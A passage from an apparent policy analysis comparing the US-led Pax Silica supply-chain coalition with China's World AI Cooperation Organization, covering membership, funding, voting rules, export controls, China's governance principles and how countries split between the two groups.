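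The coalition grew most at its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June. Helberg announced nine new parties, including the European Union, Germany, Greece, Argentina, Chile, Kazakhstan and Panama, and put the total at 22. A day later the news agency IANS reported 24 in *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026), and by August ITIF counted 25.

Some of the confusion comes from partners that take part without signing. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, but the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* notes that Taiwan has not signed. It issued a joint statement with Washington in January 2026 instead. Accounts of the Netherlands also differ. In the spring the Atlantic Council described it as a partner that had chosen not to sign despite repeated American overtures, but in June Helberg listed it among those that had officially joined.

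According to the Italian outlet Startmag, the EU signed on the Tuesday of summit week. The European Commission announced the signature on 25 June and presented it as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty", shortly after adopting a package of measures by that name. Helberg made nearly the opposite case for the initiative. In remarks to the Financial Times that Brussels Report (2026) quotes, he offered "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative to the "digital sovereignty" of the UN's Global Digital Compact, which he thought would lead countries to duplicate each other's investments. Both sides could sign the declaration because it doesn't settle this disagreement.

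Italy signed at the end of July. In September, Lithuania's foreign minister said in Washington that the country planned to join, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026). The Lithuanian government has put the declaration on its website but does not seem to have signed it by early December.

### Membership by contribution

In practice, admission depends on what a country can add to the supply chain. The Atlantic Council assesses the members as of early 2026 by what they contribute. Japan and South Korea manufacture semiconductors, Australia has critical minerals, and Britain and Israel specialise in parts of chip design. India supplies engineers and some mineral processing, Singapore connects the region's networks, and Sweden makes 5G equipment. Qatar and the UAE provide energy and large amounts of state capital.

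Helberg defends this as a strength. He told Jewish Insider that Israel and Qatar, which are deeply hostile to each other, had signed the same document and so agreed that "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies". He also argues that the G7 and G20 are not built to manage the AI economy. At the Hudson Institute he described three races: to make the best technology, to make American-led systems "the global default", and to secure the supply chain. In the third, he said, opponents were using dependency "as a leash". None of the three requires a partner to hold elections, since a mine or a sovereign wealth fund is just as useful to the supply chain if it belongs to a monarchy.

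The table compares Pax Silica with the coalition that Amodei proposed in June 2026, the most detailed version of a coalition of democracies.

| Element | Amodei's coalition | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Safeguards against repression; like-minded democracies first | A contribution to the AI supply chain |
| Chips and equipment | Members share them freely | Signatories "endeavor" to give trusted partners access |
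| Denial to outsiders | Joint denial to adversaries | Cooperation in enforcing each member's own policies; no target named |
| Model safety | Compatible rules on testing for four kinds of risk | No duty |
| Economic gains | Shared drug approvals, help with job losses, aid to poorer countries | Joint investment, research and logistics |
| Defence | AI-run cyberdefences, drones, shared intelligence | A general intention to cooperate on national security |
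| Repression at home | Members bind themselves in law | No condition |
| Growth | Rising pressure on outsiders until, ideally, all join | New signatures, with no stated goal |

Pax Silica and Amodei's plan overlap on supply chains and, loosely, on economic gains. Pax Silica either omits the plan's other elements or covers them with a general phrase. A supporter of the plan could treat Pax Silica as a first stage, since Amodei also wants to admit less aligned countries eventually. But he would make them meet the coalition's standards before joining. Washington would now have to impose conditions on governments that joined without any, and Qatar and the UAE have little reason to accept them.

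Choosing members for their resources also creates a problem for the supply chain itself. Elcano reports that China was already getting some advanced chips through smugglers in the UAE and Taiwan, and computing power from Chinese-funded data centres in Malaysia and Singapore. The UAE and Singapore are members, which may make it easier for Washington to close these routes, but the declaration obliges neither government to act.

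The test for membership has also become looser as the group has grown. Panama's shipping route and the minerals of Chile and Kazakhstan fill gaps, but "the world's most technologically advanced economies" no longer describes the membership well. Canada has not signed, though it would pass either test. It has minerals, is a democracy and attended the launch as a guest. Bean says critics commonly complain that the initiative lacks Canada and Mexico, is unfocused and is centred on the United States, but he still considers it better placed than the alternatives.

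### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the June summit the State Department also collected signatures for a separate joint statement on AI itself. By August, 35 countries had signed it, ten more than had signed the declaration. A country can sign one without the other, as Bahrain did when it signed the statement without being a member of Pax Silica, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

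Its first priority is "pro-innovation regulation". In the text that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, signatories support policies that advance innovation and investment, and want a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test, deploy and scale "secure and trusted" AI. They also plan joint research on energy, minerals and semiconductors. Middle East AI News reports that they will also explore joint exports of AI technology packages, widen access to compute, and make it easier for venture capital to cross borders.

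MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the declaration as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. This fits what Helberg had said when India joined in February. He promised "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation", as New India Abroad reports, and said the United States would resist "burdensome regulations" that reach beyond the borders of the country that makes them.

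This is the closest Pax Silica has come to a shared position on governing AI, and it leans against the mandatory testing that Amodei wants coalition members to adopt. The two could be reconciled, because a government could require tests for the few most dangerous models and still call its rules pro-growth, and "secure" could be read broadly. But the statement doesn't call for mandatory tests, and a government that opposed them could cite it.

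### Funds, factories and freight

On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor infrastructure. It hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would contribute too. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of the money Congress had appropriated or how much the department had spent. Based on CNAS's figures for the cost of a chip factory, the full $250 million would pay for at most a fortieth of one, though it would go further in mineral processing.

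The main logistics scheme is in Panama. In June Helberg announced PaxPass, an application to speed up shipments of goods for the AI industry, and $50 million in promised American funding for it. On 12 August the State Department gave applicants eight days to bid for what looks like the same project under the name Silicon Highway. The system would verify cargo cryptographically, use AI to assess the risk of each shipment, and speed qualifying goods through customs. The public listing gave a ceiling of $50 million for each award but an estimated total of $0, and the department has not explained the discrepancy. By mid-November Bureaucracy Times had not been able to confirm that anyone had won the award or that operations had begun.

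If built, Silicon Highway could give members faster passage through a major shipping route than outsiders get. It would also collect manifests and customs declarations from many companies, and it's unclear who would see that data or how a company could appeal if the system marked its cargo as risky.

Other projects are at a similar stage. The United States and Kazakhstan plan an economic security zone for minerals. Stanford University is to help design the Foundry School, a training programme for engineers and entrepreneurs in member countries. A 4,000-acre industrial hub is planned at New Clark City in the Philippines. In May the head of the state agency developing the site said that Washington had asked for American law to apply there and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity, and that Manila had refused. Helberg denied having sought immunity.

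A coalition could do the most good in minerals, where it also has the furthest to go. According to Elcano, China refines almost 90% of the world's rare earths, and some dependence on China will probably last at least a decade whatever the partners build. The Atlantic Council wanted a fund to build refineries in the countries that mine the ore, and warned that shutting those countries out would give rivals an opening. The accession of Chile and Kazakhstan partly addresses this concern, as would the Kazakh zone if it includes processing as well as extraction.

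The Atlantic Council also asked for skilled workers to be able to move freely between member countries, with mutual recognition of their qualifications. The Foundry School covers training but not movement. The Council wanted common standards too, so that a product approved in one member's market would be ready for another's.

### What has changed after a year

Pax Silica passed 20 members in under seven months, a size that Cohen and Fontaine had hoped their proposed T-12 would reach in five years. The comparison slightly overstates Washington's success, because Pax Silica dropped the hardest entry requirement, which made it easier to expand.

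Policies that members have changed because of Pax Silica are harder to find. Elcano judged, when the group was new, that it introduced no new semiconductor policy and served mainly as a signal that countries hoping to stay equally close to Washington and Beijing would have to choose if they wanted a place at the frontier. Those that chose Washington would count as allies and get priority in a crisis, while the rest would be clients who could still buy chips on American terms.

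**Investment** is where the coalition has made the most progress. The Atlantic Council reports that at least three members have committed funding through their sovereign wealth funds. But such investment need not depend on the declaration. The United States was already working with the UAE through a bilateral AI Acceleration Partnership, which Helberg praised at the June summit (The National, 2026). Taiwan cooperates closely without having signed, although Stimson considers it perhaps the most indispensable partner.

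Access to American technology is more doubtful. Signatories can use a "concierge" service to buy American AI products. But foreign companies appear to be ineligible for the consortia that assemble packages for the Commerce Department's AI export programme, so partners can buy the full set of technologies more easily than they can supply parts of it. In February a White House official announced an initiative to bring partners' companies in, but the Commerce Department's guidance in March didn't mention it.

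**Export controls** show the least effect from the coalition. Japan and the Netherlands coordinated limits on chip-making equipment with Washington after October 2022, long before the declaration. Washington can also use its Foreign Direct Product Rule to block foreign sales of goods made with even a little American technology. In the month of the launch, it loosened its own controls by letting approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a much more capable chip than the H20 they could legally buy before. Elcano reads this as a plan to stay six to 18 months ahead while sales of older chips pay for newer ones. The American restrictions of November 2026 tightened controls, but there is no sign that the group decided on either step.

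The San Francisco Declaration, which ten members signed on 15 November 2026 at a "Founders Retreat", might eventually change this. It provides for five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and the security of technology, but creates no trade bans or treaty obligations. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the declaration's most useful feature, a set of shared definitions. These define sensitive technology to include software, materials, components, know-how and production processes whose improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks. The definitions prepare the way for aligned controls, because governments must first agree on what they are protecting.

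The ten signatories are the seven founders and the first three countries to join, Qatar, the UAE and India. No EU member signed, so the group now working on the security of technology lacks the Netherlands and its lithography machines. It isn't clear whether Washington invited the other members. The signatories now form an inner group within Pax Silica, and they differ more in their politics than in their usefulness to the supply chain.

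A Senate committee has called for a State Department strategy that addresses Pax Silica, though its request may not be binding. The Atlantic Council warns that partners need a reason to believe the initiative will outlast the Trump administration.

In August 2026, Washington drafted a letter warning the 35 countries in the two groups of signatories that they could not also join China's framework, according to The Next Web's *Pax Silica: US tells 35 countries to pick a side on AI* (2026). Neither of the texts they signed contains this condition, and several signatories had joined on the understanding that they could keep working with both sides. The condition would place governments that had signed up for investment and faster customs in a bloc.

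## China's case for an organisation open to all states

Chinese officials had been promising that joining WAICO would not affect a country's cooperation with third parties, the opposite of what Washington's draft letter threatened. *World AI Cooperation Organization to Focus on Three Areas of Work* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, CCTV News, attributes this assurance to unnamed sources. It fits the Chinese government's position since 2023 that every state has a right to AI and to a say in its rules, and that no group of states should restrict either.

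### GAIGI's principles

GAIGI is a list of eleven short proposals. It remains the government's basic statement on AI governance, and China (2025) submitted it to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development two years after Xi announced it.

Under the proposal on sovereignty, anyone who supplies AI products or services to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws. The Chinese government also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs, social system or social order. A government that fears foreign deepfakes before an election has good reason to support this, and so does one that wants to keep its own record out of foreign chatbots' answers, because the principle protects states and leaves each state to decide how far to protect its citizens.

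A second proposal would give all countries equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. The words "social system" are important because China's government rejects outright a test like the T-12's, which only democracies could pass. It opposes drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI. It also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase that plainly covers American chip controls.

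China's objection, as worded, covers only groups that obstruct others, so a club whose members share research and withhold nothing from outsiders would be acceptable. China could hardly object to every group with limited membership, since it belongs to several, such as BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. The objection applies fully to Amodei's coalition, which would deny chips to adversaries. Whether it applies to Pax Silica depends on what the signatories end up withholding together.

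GAIGI includes more safety proposals than its critics sometimes acknowledge. It calls on developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, keep it under human control at all times, and build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. It asks governments to set up risk-based testing and manage systems in tiers, with stricter treatment for more dangerous ones. It also urges all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent about military AI. Other proposals cover privacy, discrimination, ethics reviews and the use of AI to guard against AI risks. All of these proposals are advisory, and states have made no commitment to follow them.

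In the last proposal, the government says it wants developing countries to have more of a voice and supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on creating an international body to govern AI. In 2023, then, China had in mind a body that would come out of talks at the UN.

### The Action Plan and Li Qiang's proposal

The World AI Conference in July 2025 produced a longer document, the *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), which opens by describing AI as a potential "international public good". Economists use the term public good for something that many people can use without leaving less for others. A published model comes close to this because anyone can copy the file, whereas a chip in a data centre that is working for one user can't work for another. China can therefore share models much more easily than compute, which its own companies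 are short of.

The plan turns GAIGI's general proposals into areas of work. It calls for clean power, networks and data centres, and for helping poorer countries obtain them. It also covers open-source communities, the supply of data, AI's energy consumption and governments' use of AI. It proposes setting technical standards through existing bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. On safety, the plan adds two proposals that GAIGI lacked, for sharing information about threats and for making joint arrangements for emergencies. It also backs the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, neither of which existed in 2023. The conference adopted the plan as an appeal to governments, companies and others, so it is not binding.

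Li Qiang proposed the new organisation at the same conference. According to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), he pointed to deepfakes, the proliferation of AI and hallucinations (false statements that models produce). He described global governance as fragmented and wanted countries to agree on a common framework soon. He also offered the world more "Chinese solutions". Outlook Business reports that the Chinese official Ma Zhaoxu said the organisation would be open to any willing government and would work on guidelines first.

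A year of preparation followed, and Caixin Global reports that the work sped up after China and Zambia promoted AI training and capacity at the UN's headquarters in New York. By June 2026 the government was presenting WAICO mainly as a response to requests from poorer countries, and it put less emphasis on common rules, the main reason Li had given. At a press conference that month, CGTN reported, it described the organisation as an answer to "the call of the Global South" for help in closing the gap in digital technology and AI.

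### What the WAICO agreement contains

The agreement that 29 states signed on 16 July contains little detail. According to Magliveras, its Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to develop AI that serves people and is available to all, to widen cooperation in a fair and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the gap in access to AI, and to address the risks of AI together.

Article 3 turns these into functions. WAICO is to match members that need technology with members that can supply it, and to help members build the skills and institutions that AI requires. It is also to align their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, encourage joint research and open-source work, and cooperate with other international organisations. The article limits this work to civilian AI, so GAIGI's appeal for prudence in military AI falls outside WAICO's remit. Amodei, by contrast,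 wants his coalition to cooperate on drones and cyberdefence.

WAICO has two organs, a Council of member states that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Each year the Council meets in plenary session and elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", though Magliveras finds nothing in the text on the chairperson's powers. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, reports that the Council can also set up working groups and grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations. Observer status could suit a Pax Silica member that wants to follow the work without joining, though Washington might object to that too.

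**Voting.** The Council can act only if two-thirds of the members attend. It seeks consensus first, but if it cannot reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", it decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. The table applies these rules to three sizes of membership, assuming nobody abstains.

| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if everyone attends |
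|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives slightly lower numbers, 13 votes with 29 members and one vote with three, but a two-thirds majority requires 14 of the 20 members present in the first case and both members present in the second. One vote would be enough in the second case only if the other member present abstained and the Council didn't count abstentions as votes. He mentions no veto and no extra votes for large members, so on paper the others could outvote China.

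Magliveras's larger worry about small numbers is sound. Three ratifications are enough to bring the agreement into force, so he fears that WAICO could start as little more than a bilateral arrangement. The agreement leaves the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of contributions to the Council, so three governments could settle all of these before the other signatories had a vote. Later members could change them only if they had enough votes.

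WAICO's members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The Council can also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose this model. WAICO may also earn money from its projects and accept gifts from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve these gifts, and they may not distort WAICO's purposes. A Chinese AI company could therefore help fund the body that aligns members' technical standards, if the Council agreed.

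**Leaving.** A member can leave by giving at least a year's notice, but must still settle what it owes.

WAICO's members undertake to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, and one of its functions is to promote convergence with the UN's work on AI. But it is outside the UN system, a departure from China's position in 2023, when it wanted the UN to discuss such an institution. Chinese officials present WAICO as supporting the UN, and CCTV News lists help with the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology, among WAICO's three priorities. Magliveras thinks that if WAICO produced real rules, the UN would find it hard to exclude it from UN talks.

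### Safety without enforceable duties

In Magliveras's account of WAICO, members' firmest duty is to pay the annual contribution. None of the provisions described there obliges a member to test a model, report an accident or delay a dangerous release, or allows the Council or the Secretariat to inspect a laboratory or penalise a government. WAICO's purposes include safety, unlike Pax Silica's, but neither group's text requires a government to do anything about the safety of frontier models.

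WAICO could still add safety rules later. Magliveras thinks it could adopt legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, and the voting rule would allow a large majority to do so over some members' objections. But this would be hard to reconcile with how Chinese sources have described the organisation. The same CCTV News report that said members could deal freely with third parties also said WAICO would put no "unnecessary" limits on their AI development. A test for dangerous capabilities might count as a necessary limit, though the report gives no examples.

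A binding rule on frontier models would also mostly affect China. SESEC notes that most member states have limited technological capabilities, so the companies that would have to change are largely Chinese. The obstacle is therefore simpler than for most treaties, because few other members would have much to lose by agreeing if Beijing wanted such a rule for its own developers. Beijing could also impose the tests at home without waiting for the Council. Neither measure would apply to the American companies, whose government is not a member.

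### The launch and the first ratification

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing, and Xi opened the World AI Conference the next day. Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi called the founding a major step in answering the Global South. Eight more countries soon joined the original 29, bringing membership to 37. Five of them signed together in the presence of a Chinese official, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By early November the ministry counted 38 members, and it calls them all founding members.

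Xi also made three offers. Over five years China will provide 5,000 places on AI training courses for people from developing countries. It will set up centres for applying AI with regional groups such as the African Union, the Arab League and ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. And it will install its Mazu system, which uses AI to warn of dangerous weather, in 30 countries.

The weather system may be the most useful of these, because flood warnings help even people who will never use a chatbot. The training offer is modest, at 1,000 places a year, or about 27 for each of the other 37 members, and fewer if developing countries outside WAICO take some. All three are promises by the Chinese government, which could have made them without founding an organisation, and they don't depend on a vote of WAICO's Council.

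China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November. The decision is one sentence long and attaches no conditions (Beijing Daily, *Decision of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress*, 2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that ratifying first showed China's "sincere" commitment to setting up the organisation. He invited more countries to join and said the work would concentrate on practical cooperation and training for the Global South (Cao and Sun, *Foreign Ministry: More Countries Welcome to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization*, Xinhua, 2026).

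Less than four months from signature to ratification is fast. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, had no ratifications when Magliveras wrote in August 2026. But that convention concerns how governments protect rights, so a parliament has more to examine in it than in an agreement that mainly requires members to pay a subscription.

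After China ratified the agreement, WAICO still needed two more ratifications to come into existence. In August SESEC found that its leadership and governance were unsettled, and Guo named no head, budget or first programme in the remarks that Cao and Sun quote. There can be no Council to choose a chairperson until the agreement takes effect. The headquarters will be in Shanghai, and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, has offered to host an office for Central Asia.

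### The argument from capacity and consent

Chinese officials rarely set out their whole argument in one place, but readers can piece it together from their documents. They argue that most states lack the means to build or govern advanced AI, and that keeping these states out of the technology harms them, whatever the reason. They also argue that rules are legitimate only if the states they bind have agreed to them, and that a country can't make AI safe unless it also has a share in developing it. If these claims are right, the body that governs AI should admit every state, begin by building capacity, and make its rules by consensus.

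The claim about capacity is hard to dispute, since few governments could test a frontier model if a company gave them one. Poorer countries have also had little part in making the rules. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a UN advisory body, compared seven international AI governance initiatives from outside the UN and found that the G7 countries took part in all of them, while 118 countries took part in none. *Global AI Governance Depends on Action* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, also describes developing countries as seriously under-represented.

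It is less clear whether WAICO can supply what these countries lack. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, told the Shanghai conference that developing countries needed broader access to advanced models and computing power. China can meet the first need with its open models, which Guterres praised it for publishing. A ministry or local company can adapt such a model to its own language without asking anyone's permission. But it still needs computers to run the model, and Huawei makes only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does. The agreement lets WAICO match countries that need computing power with those that have some to spare, but it doesn't oblige anyone to provide it.

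Chinese officials are less convincing when they blame exclusive groups for the gap. Lesotho, which signed the agreement, has no frontier AI industry because it is small and poor, and it would still have none if every export control were lifted. The controls were designed mainly to hold back China. When Chinese officials speak of exclusion, they combine their own complaint about being denied chips they could afford with the complaint of countries that could not buy many chips anyway. A poor country might accept China's help with training and still see no reason to support China against export controls on lithography machines.

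The complaint is reasonable for countries in between, such as India, which had money, customers and peaceful intentions but still faced limits under the Biden administration's tiers. Amodei's plan to put growing pressure on outsiders would create a similar problem, because a government that has done nothing hostile could fairly object if it lost access to medical or farming technology to pressure it into joining.

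The best argument in China's case is that states should consent to the rules they follow. Under Jain and Kroenig's plan, democracies would settle norms first, and most of the world could then only accept or reject them. That is a poor offer for most governments, because they would often have to follow the rules even if they rejected them, since imported AI models are built to the standards of the country that makes them. A seat on the WAICO Council at least gives these governments a vote.

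But the principle also counts against WAICO. Its Council can overrule up to a third of the members voting, so a state may be subject to a decision it opposed. More seriously, rules for frontier AI need the consent of the countries where companies develop it, and the most important of these, the United States, hasn't joined. Although WAICO is open to all states, it represents only its members. Supporters of a coalition of democracies would add that a government's consent isn't always that of its people. This is true, and it would weaken the legitimacy of the UN in the same way.

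The remaining claim is that development and safety belong together. In his speech at the conference, which the People's Daily (2026) printed, Xi asked how people should live with machines once they begin to think, and how to guarantee safety once algorithms take part in decisions. He treated these, along with how to share the benefits, as questions for every country. There are two good reasons to link development and safety. A government without its own experts can't check a model, notice that criminals are misusing it, or respond when a system fails. And a country that gets nothing from AI has little reason to accept burdensome limits on it for other people's sake.

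The two aims can also conflict, and Chinese documents offer little guidance on what to do when they do. GAIGI supports both open-source sharing and joint efforts to keep AI from terrorists. These are compatible for most models, but not for one that could help someone build a biological weapon, because a developer can't take back a model once it is published. GAIGI's proposal for testing by level of risk suggests a solution, which is to publish a model only after it has passed. For this to work internationally, countries would have to agree on who does the testing and what result stops a release. At the Shanghai conference, Guterres called for mutually recognised standards on testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability, but according to Magliveras, the WAICO agreement doesn't require members to adopt any.

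### China's own controls

One objection is that China does much of what it criticises, both at home and abroad. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require chatbots offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and to avoid content that could incite people to subvert the state. Companies whose services could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A foreign chatbot that answers freely about Chinese politics could not lawfully operate under these rules. China proposed WAICO but does not itself have the open and non-discriminatory environment for AI that the organisation's members say they want.

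China replies with GAIGI's principle of sovereignty, under which each state decides which AI services to allow on its territory. The position is consistent, because China recognises for every other state the right it claims for itself. Joining WAICO does not require a state to censor anything, and members can have a free press and uncensored chatbots. Many governments that dislike Chinese censorship would still not want another country to write their rules on speech.

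China's organisation gives up any means of protecting people from their own government. GAIGI has lines on privacy and discrimination, but each state interprets them for itself. If a member used AI to track dissidents, the other members would have a principle against interfering and none that clearly supported it. Amodei's coalition is at least designed to set conditions on repression, though it has no good way to apply them to the United States.

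Chinese models can also spread Chinese censorship to other countries, since a model trained to avoid a subject in Beijing may also avoid it in Nairobi. Open publication helps because others can retrain a model to remove the censorship. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained an open model from DeepSeek to answer questions on subjects that Beijing censors, and published the result. A government with enough skilled engineers could do the same, though the countries that WAICO most wants to help are the least likely to have them.

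Beijing has more trouble explaining its export controls. In October 2025 the commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to sell some goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It would review applications case by case if the goods were for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. The ministry said the rule was not a ban, that it protected national security, and that civilian buyers who met the requirements would get licences. It suspended the rule in November.

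American officials defend their chip controls in much the same words. If requiring a licence for security reasons is a legitimate use of sovereignty, GAIGI's objection to "unilateral coercive measures" doesn't explain what is wrong with the American ones. China could reasonably argue that Washington's controls came first and go further, but GAIGI's objection is presented as a principle for all countries, regardless of who acted first or how far they went. Nothing in Magliveras's account of the WAICO agreement would stop China from withholding rare earths from another member.

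## Which countries joined which group

By August 2026, 62 states had signed up to Pax Silica or WAICO, and only Kazakhstan was known to have signed up to both. If 26 and 37 of the UN's 193 members had joined the two groups at random, about five would have joined both, so governments seem to be choosing between them. Regime type explains some of these choices, but less than talk of democracies against autocracies suggests. Most UN members, about 130, have joined neither group in their own name. They include Canada, France and Mexico, and 20 of them belong to the EU, which has signed the Pax Silica declaration.

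### What counts as joining

A government joins Pax Silica by signing the declaration, which Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information describes as non-binding in its *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Governments commit to even less in the AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026, formally the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which uses the phrases "express our desire" and "aspire". A Reuters report, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026), describes their agreement to the statement as symbolic, whereas members of Pax Silica also get access to shared investment opportunities.

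WAICO is based on a treaty, so joining it should be a stronger commitment, but so far it hardly is. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the countries became founding members by signing. But a government that signs a treaty subject to ratification has not yet agreed to be bound by it, so founding members that have not followed China in ratifying can still freely change their minds.

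The lists are slightly uncertain. ITIF's count of 25 Pax Silica signatories fits the known names if it leaves out the EU and the Netherlands, whose status is disputed. The table below includes the Netherlands because Helberg does, bringing the total to 26 states. It leaves out Estonia, which is an observer in some accounts and a signatory in others. For WAICO, it uses the 37 names SESEC published in August. China's foreign ministry has since counted a 38th country, and if that country also belongs to Pax Silica, two countries are in both groups.

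*Pax Silica's Cookie-Crumb Investments Will Not Feed the Philippines* (Gabriela, 2026) found that 23 of the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement were also in Pax Silica. The other 12 include Bahrain and, according to *Lietuva prisijungė prie JAV iniciatyvos stiprinti bendradarbiavimą DI srityje* (LRT, 2026), Lithuania.

### Democracies and autocracies in each group

Freedom House, an American non-profit, rates countries Free, Partly Free or Not Free by their political rights and civil liberties. The table uses the ratings from *Freedom in the World 2025*, which covers 2024, before either group existed. Freedom House has long relied on American government grants, and Beijing rejects its ratings, but changing a few disputed ratings would not change the pattern.

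| | Pax Silica | AI Opportunity Statement | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a government joins | Signs a non-binding declaration | Signs a non-binding statement | Signs a treaty, then ratifies it |
| Total | 26 states and the EU | 35 countries and regions | 37 states in August, 38 by November |
| Free | 18: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, Costa Rica, Finland, Germany, Greece, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Panama, Portugal, South Korea, Sweden, United States | Includes Japan and Lithuania | 4: Brazil, Dominica, Senegal, South Africa |
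| Partly Free | 5: El Salvador, India, Paraguay, Philippines, Singapore | Some of Pax Silica's five | 10: Georgia, Indonesia, Kenya, Lesotho, Malaysia, Mozambique, Pakistan, Serbia, Togo, Zambia |
| Not Free | 3: Kazakhstan, Qatar, UAE | Includes Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE | 23: Algeria, Belarus, Brunei, Cambodia, Cameroon, China, Congo (Brazzaville), Cuba, Ethiopia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Oman, Russia, Sudan, Tajikistan, Tanzania, Uzbekistan, Venezuela, Vietnam |
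| Also in another group | 23 signed the statement; Kazakhstan is in WAICO | 23 are in Pax Silica | Kazakhstan is in Pax Silica |

Among the Pax Silica states, Kazakhstan, Qatar and the UAE are clearly not democracies, while Singapore and El Salvador are arguable cases. One party has governed Singapore since before independence, and El Salvador's president won a second term in 2024 that the constitution appeared to forbid. India, Paraguay and the Philippines hold competitive elections, though Freedom House marks them down on other grounds.

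Freedom House rates four of WAICO's 37 members Free, but more would count as democracies if judged by their elections. Voters in Indonesia and Kenya choose their presidents in contested elections, and opposition parties have won national elections in Lesotho, Malaysia and Zambia within the past decade. Adding these five countries brings the total to at least nine democracies.

About 69% of Pax Silica's states are rated Free, compared with 11% of WAICO's, and 12% are rated Not Free, compared with 62% of WAICO's, so a country's group can usually be guessed from its rating. Ten of the twelve countries that Cohen and Fontaine wanted in their T-12 have signed Pax Silica (all but Canada and France), and none has signed the WAICO treaty. In that sense, the coalition of democracies exists within Pax Silica, which also includes some states added for their minerals, money and ports.

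But Washington isn't choosing partners by how they are governed, and the states closest to it are less democratic than the rest. Six of the ten that Combs lists as signing the San Francisco Declaration are Free, compared with 12 of the other 16 in Pax Silica. Membership doesn't follow older ties either. Brazil and Kenya, which signed the WAICO treaty, are "major non-NATO allies" of the United States, a status that brings military cooperation. Seven members of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that includes China, are in WAICO, while India and the UAE are in Pax Silica.

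### Why governments joined

**India** signed the Pax Silica declaration in February 2026 during the AI Impact Summit, which it was hosting. Opposition politicians had attacked Prime Minister Narendra Modi over India's absence from the founding group. Carnegie Endowment says India signed at an AI summit because the declaration is mainly about AI. The text mentions "artificial intelligence" seven times and "semiconductors" once, and the Indian government's Economic Survey had described the group's purpose as growth across the whole AI supply chain. India would have had only a minor role in a group about semiconductors alone. Carnegie also sees Pax Silica as the first stage of a US effort to sell American technology, which makes India a valuable customer.

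**The United Arab Emirates** joined in January 2026. Its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that the country wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". He added that the United States needed its technology deployed around the world to keep its position.

Yet the UAE has also offered Washington an unusual degree of oversight. In February the Abu Dhabi company G42 proposed a system that would continuously show where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Middle East AI News reports that the system uses cryptographic tracking instead of periodic audits, that G42 meant it as a model for other Pax Silica members, and that the UAE joined early partly to shape the rules. The proposal addresses chip smuggling better than anything in the declaration. It would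 also tie the UAE more closely to one supplier, which seems at odds with seeking autonomy, though perhaps a small state that wants the best chips has no other way to pursue it.

**Kazakhstan** signed the Pax Silica declaration on 26 June and the WAICO treaty less than three weeks later. It is hedging, keeping ties with both great powers so as not to depend on either. President Tokayev told the conference in Shanghai that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence", and he wanted every state to have the chance to build its own digital infrastructure. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published in October 2026 by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the country needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules.

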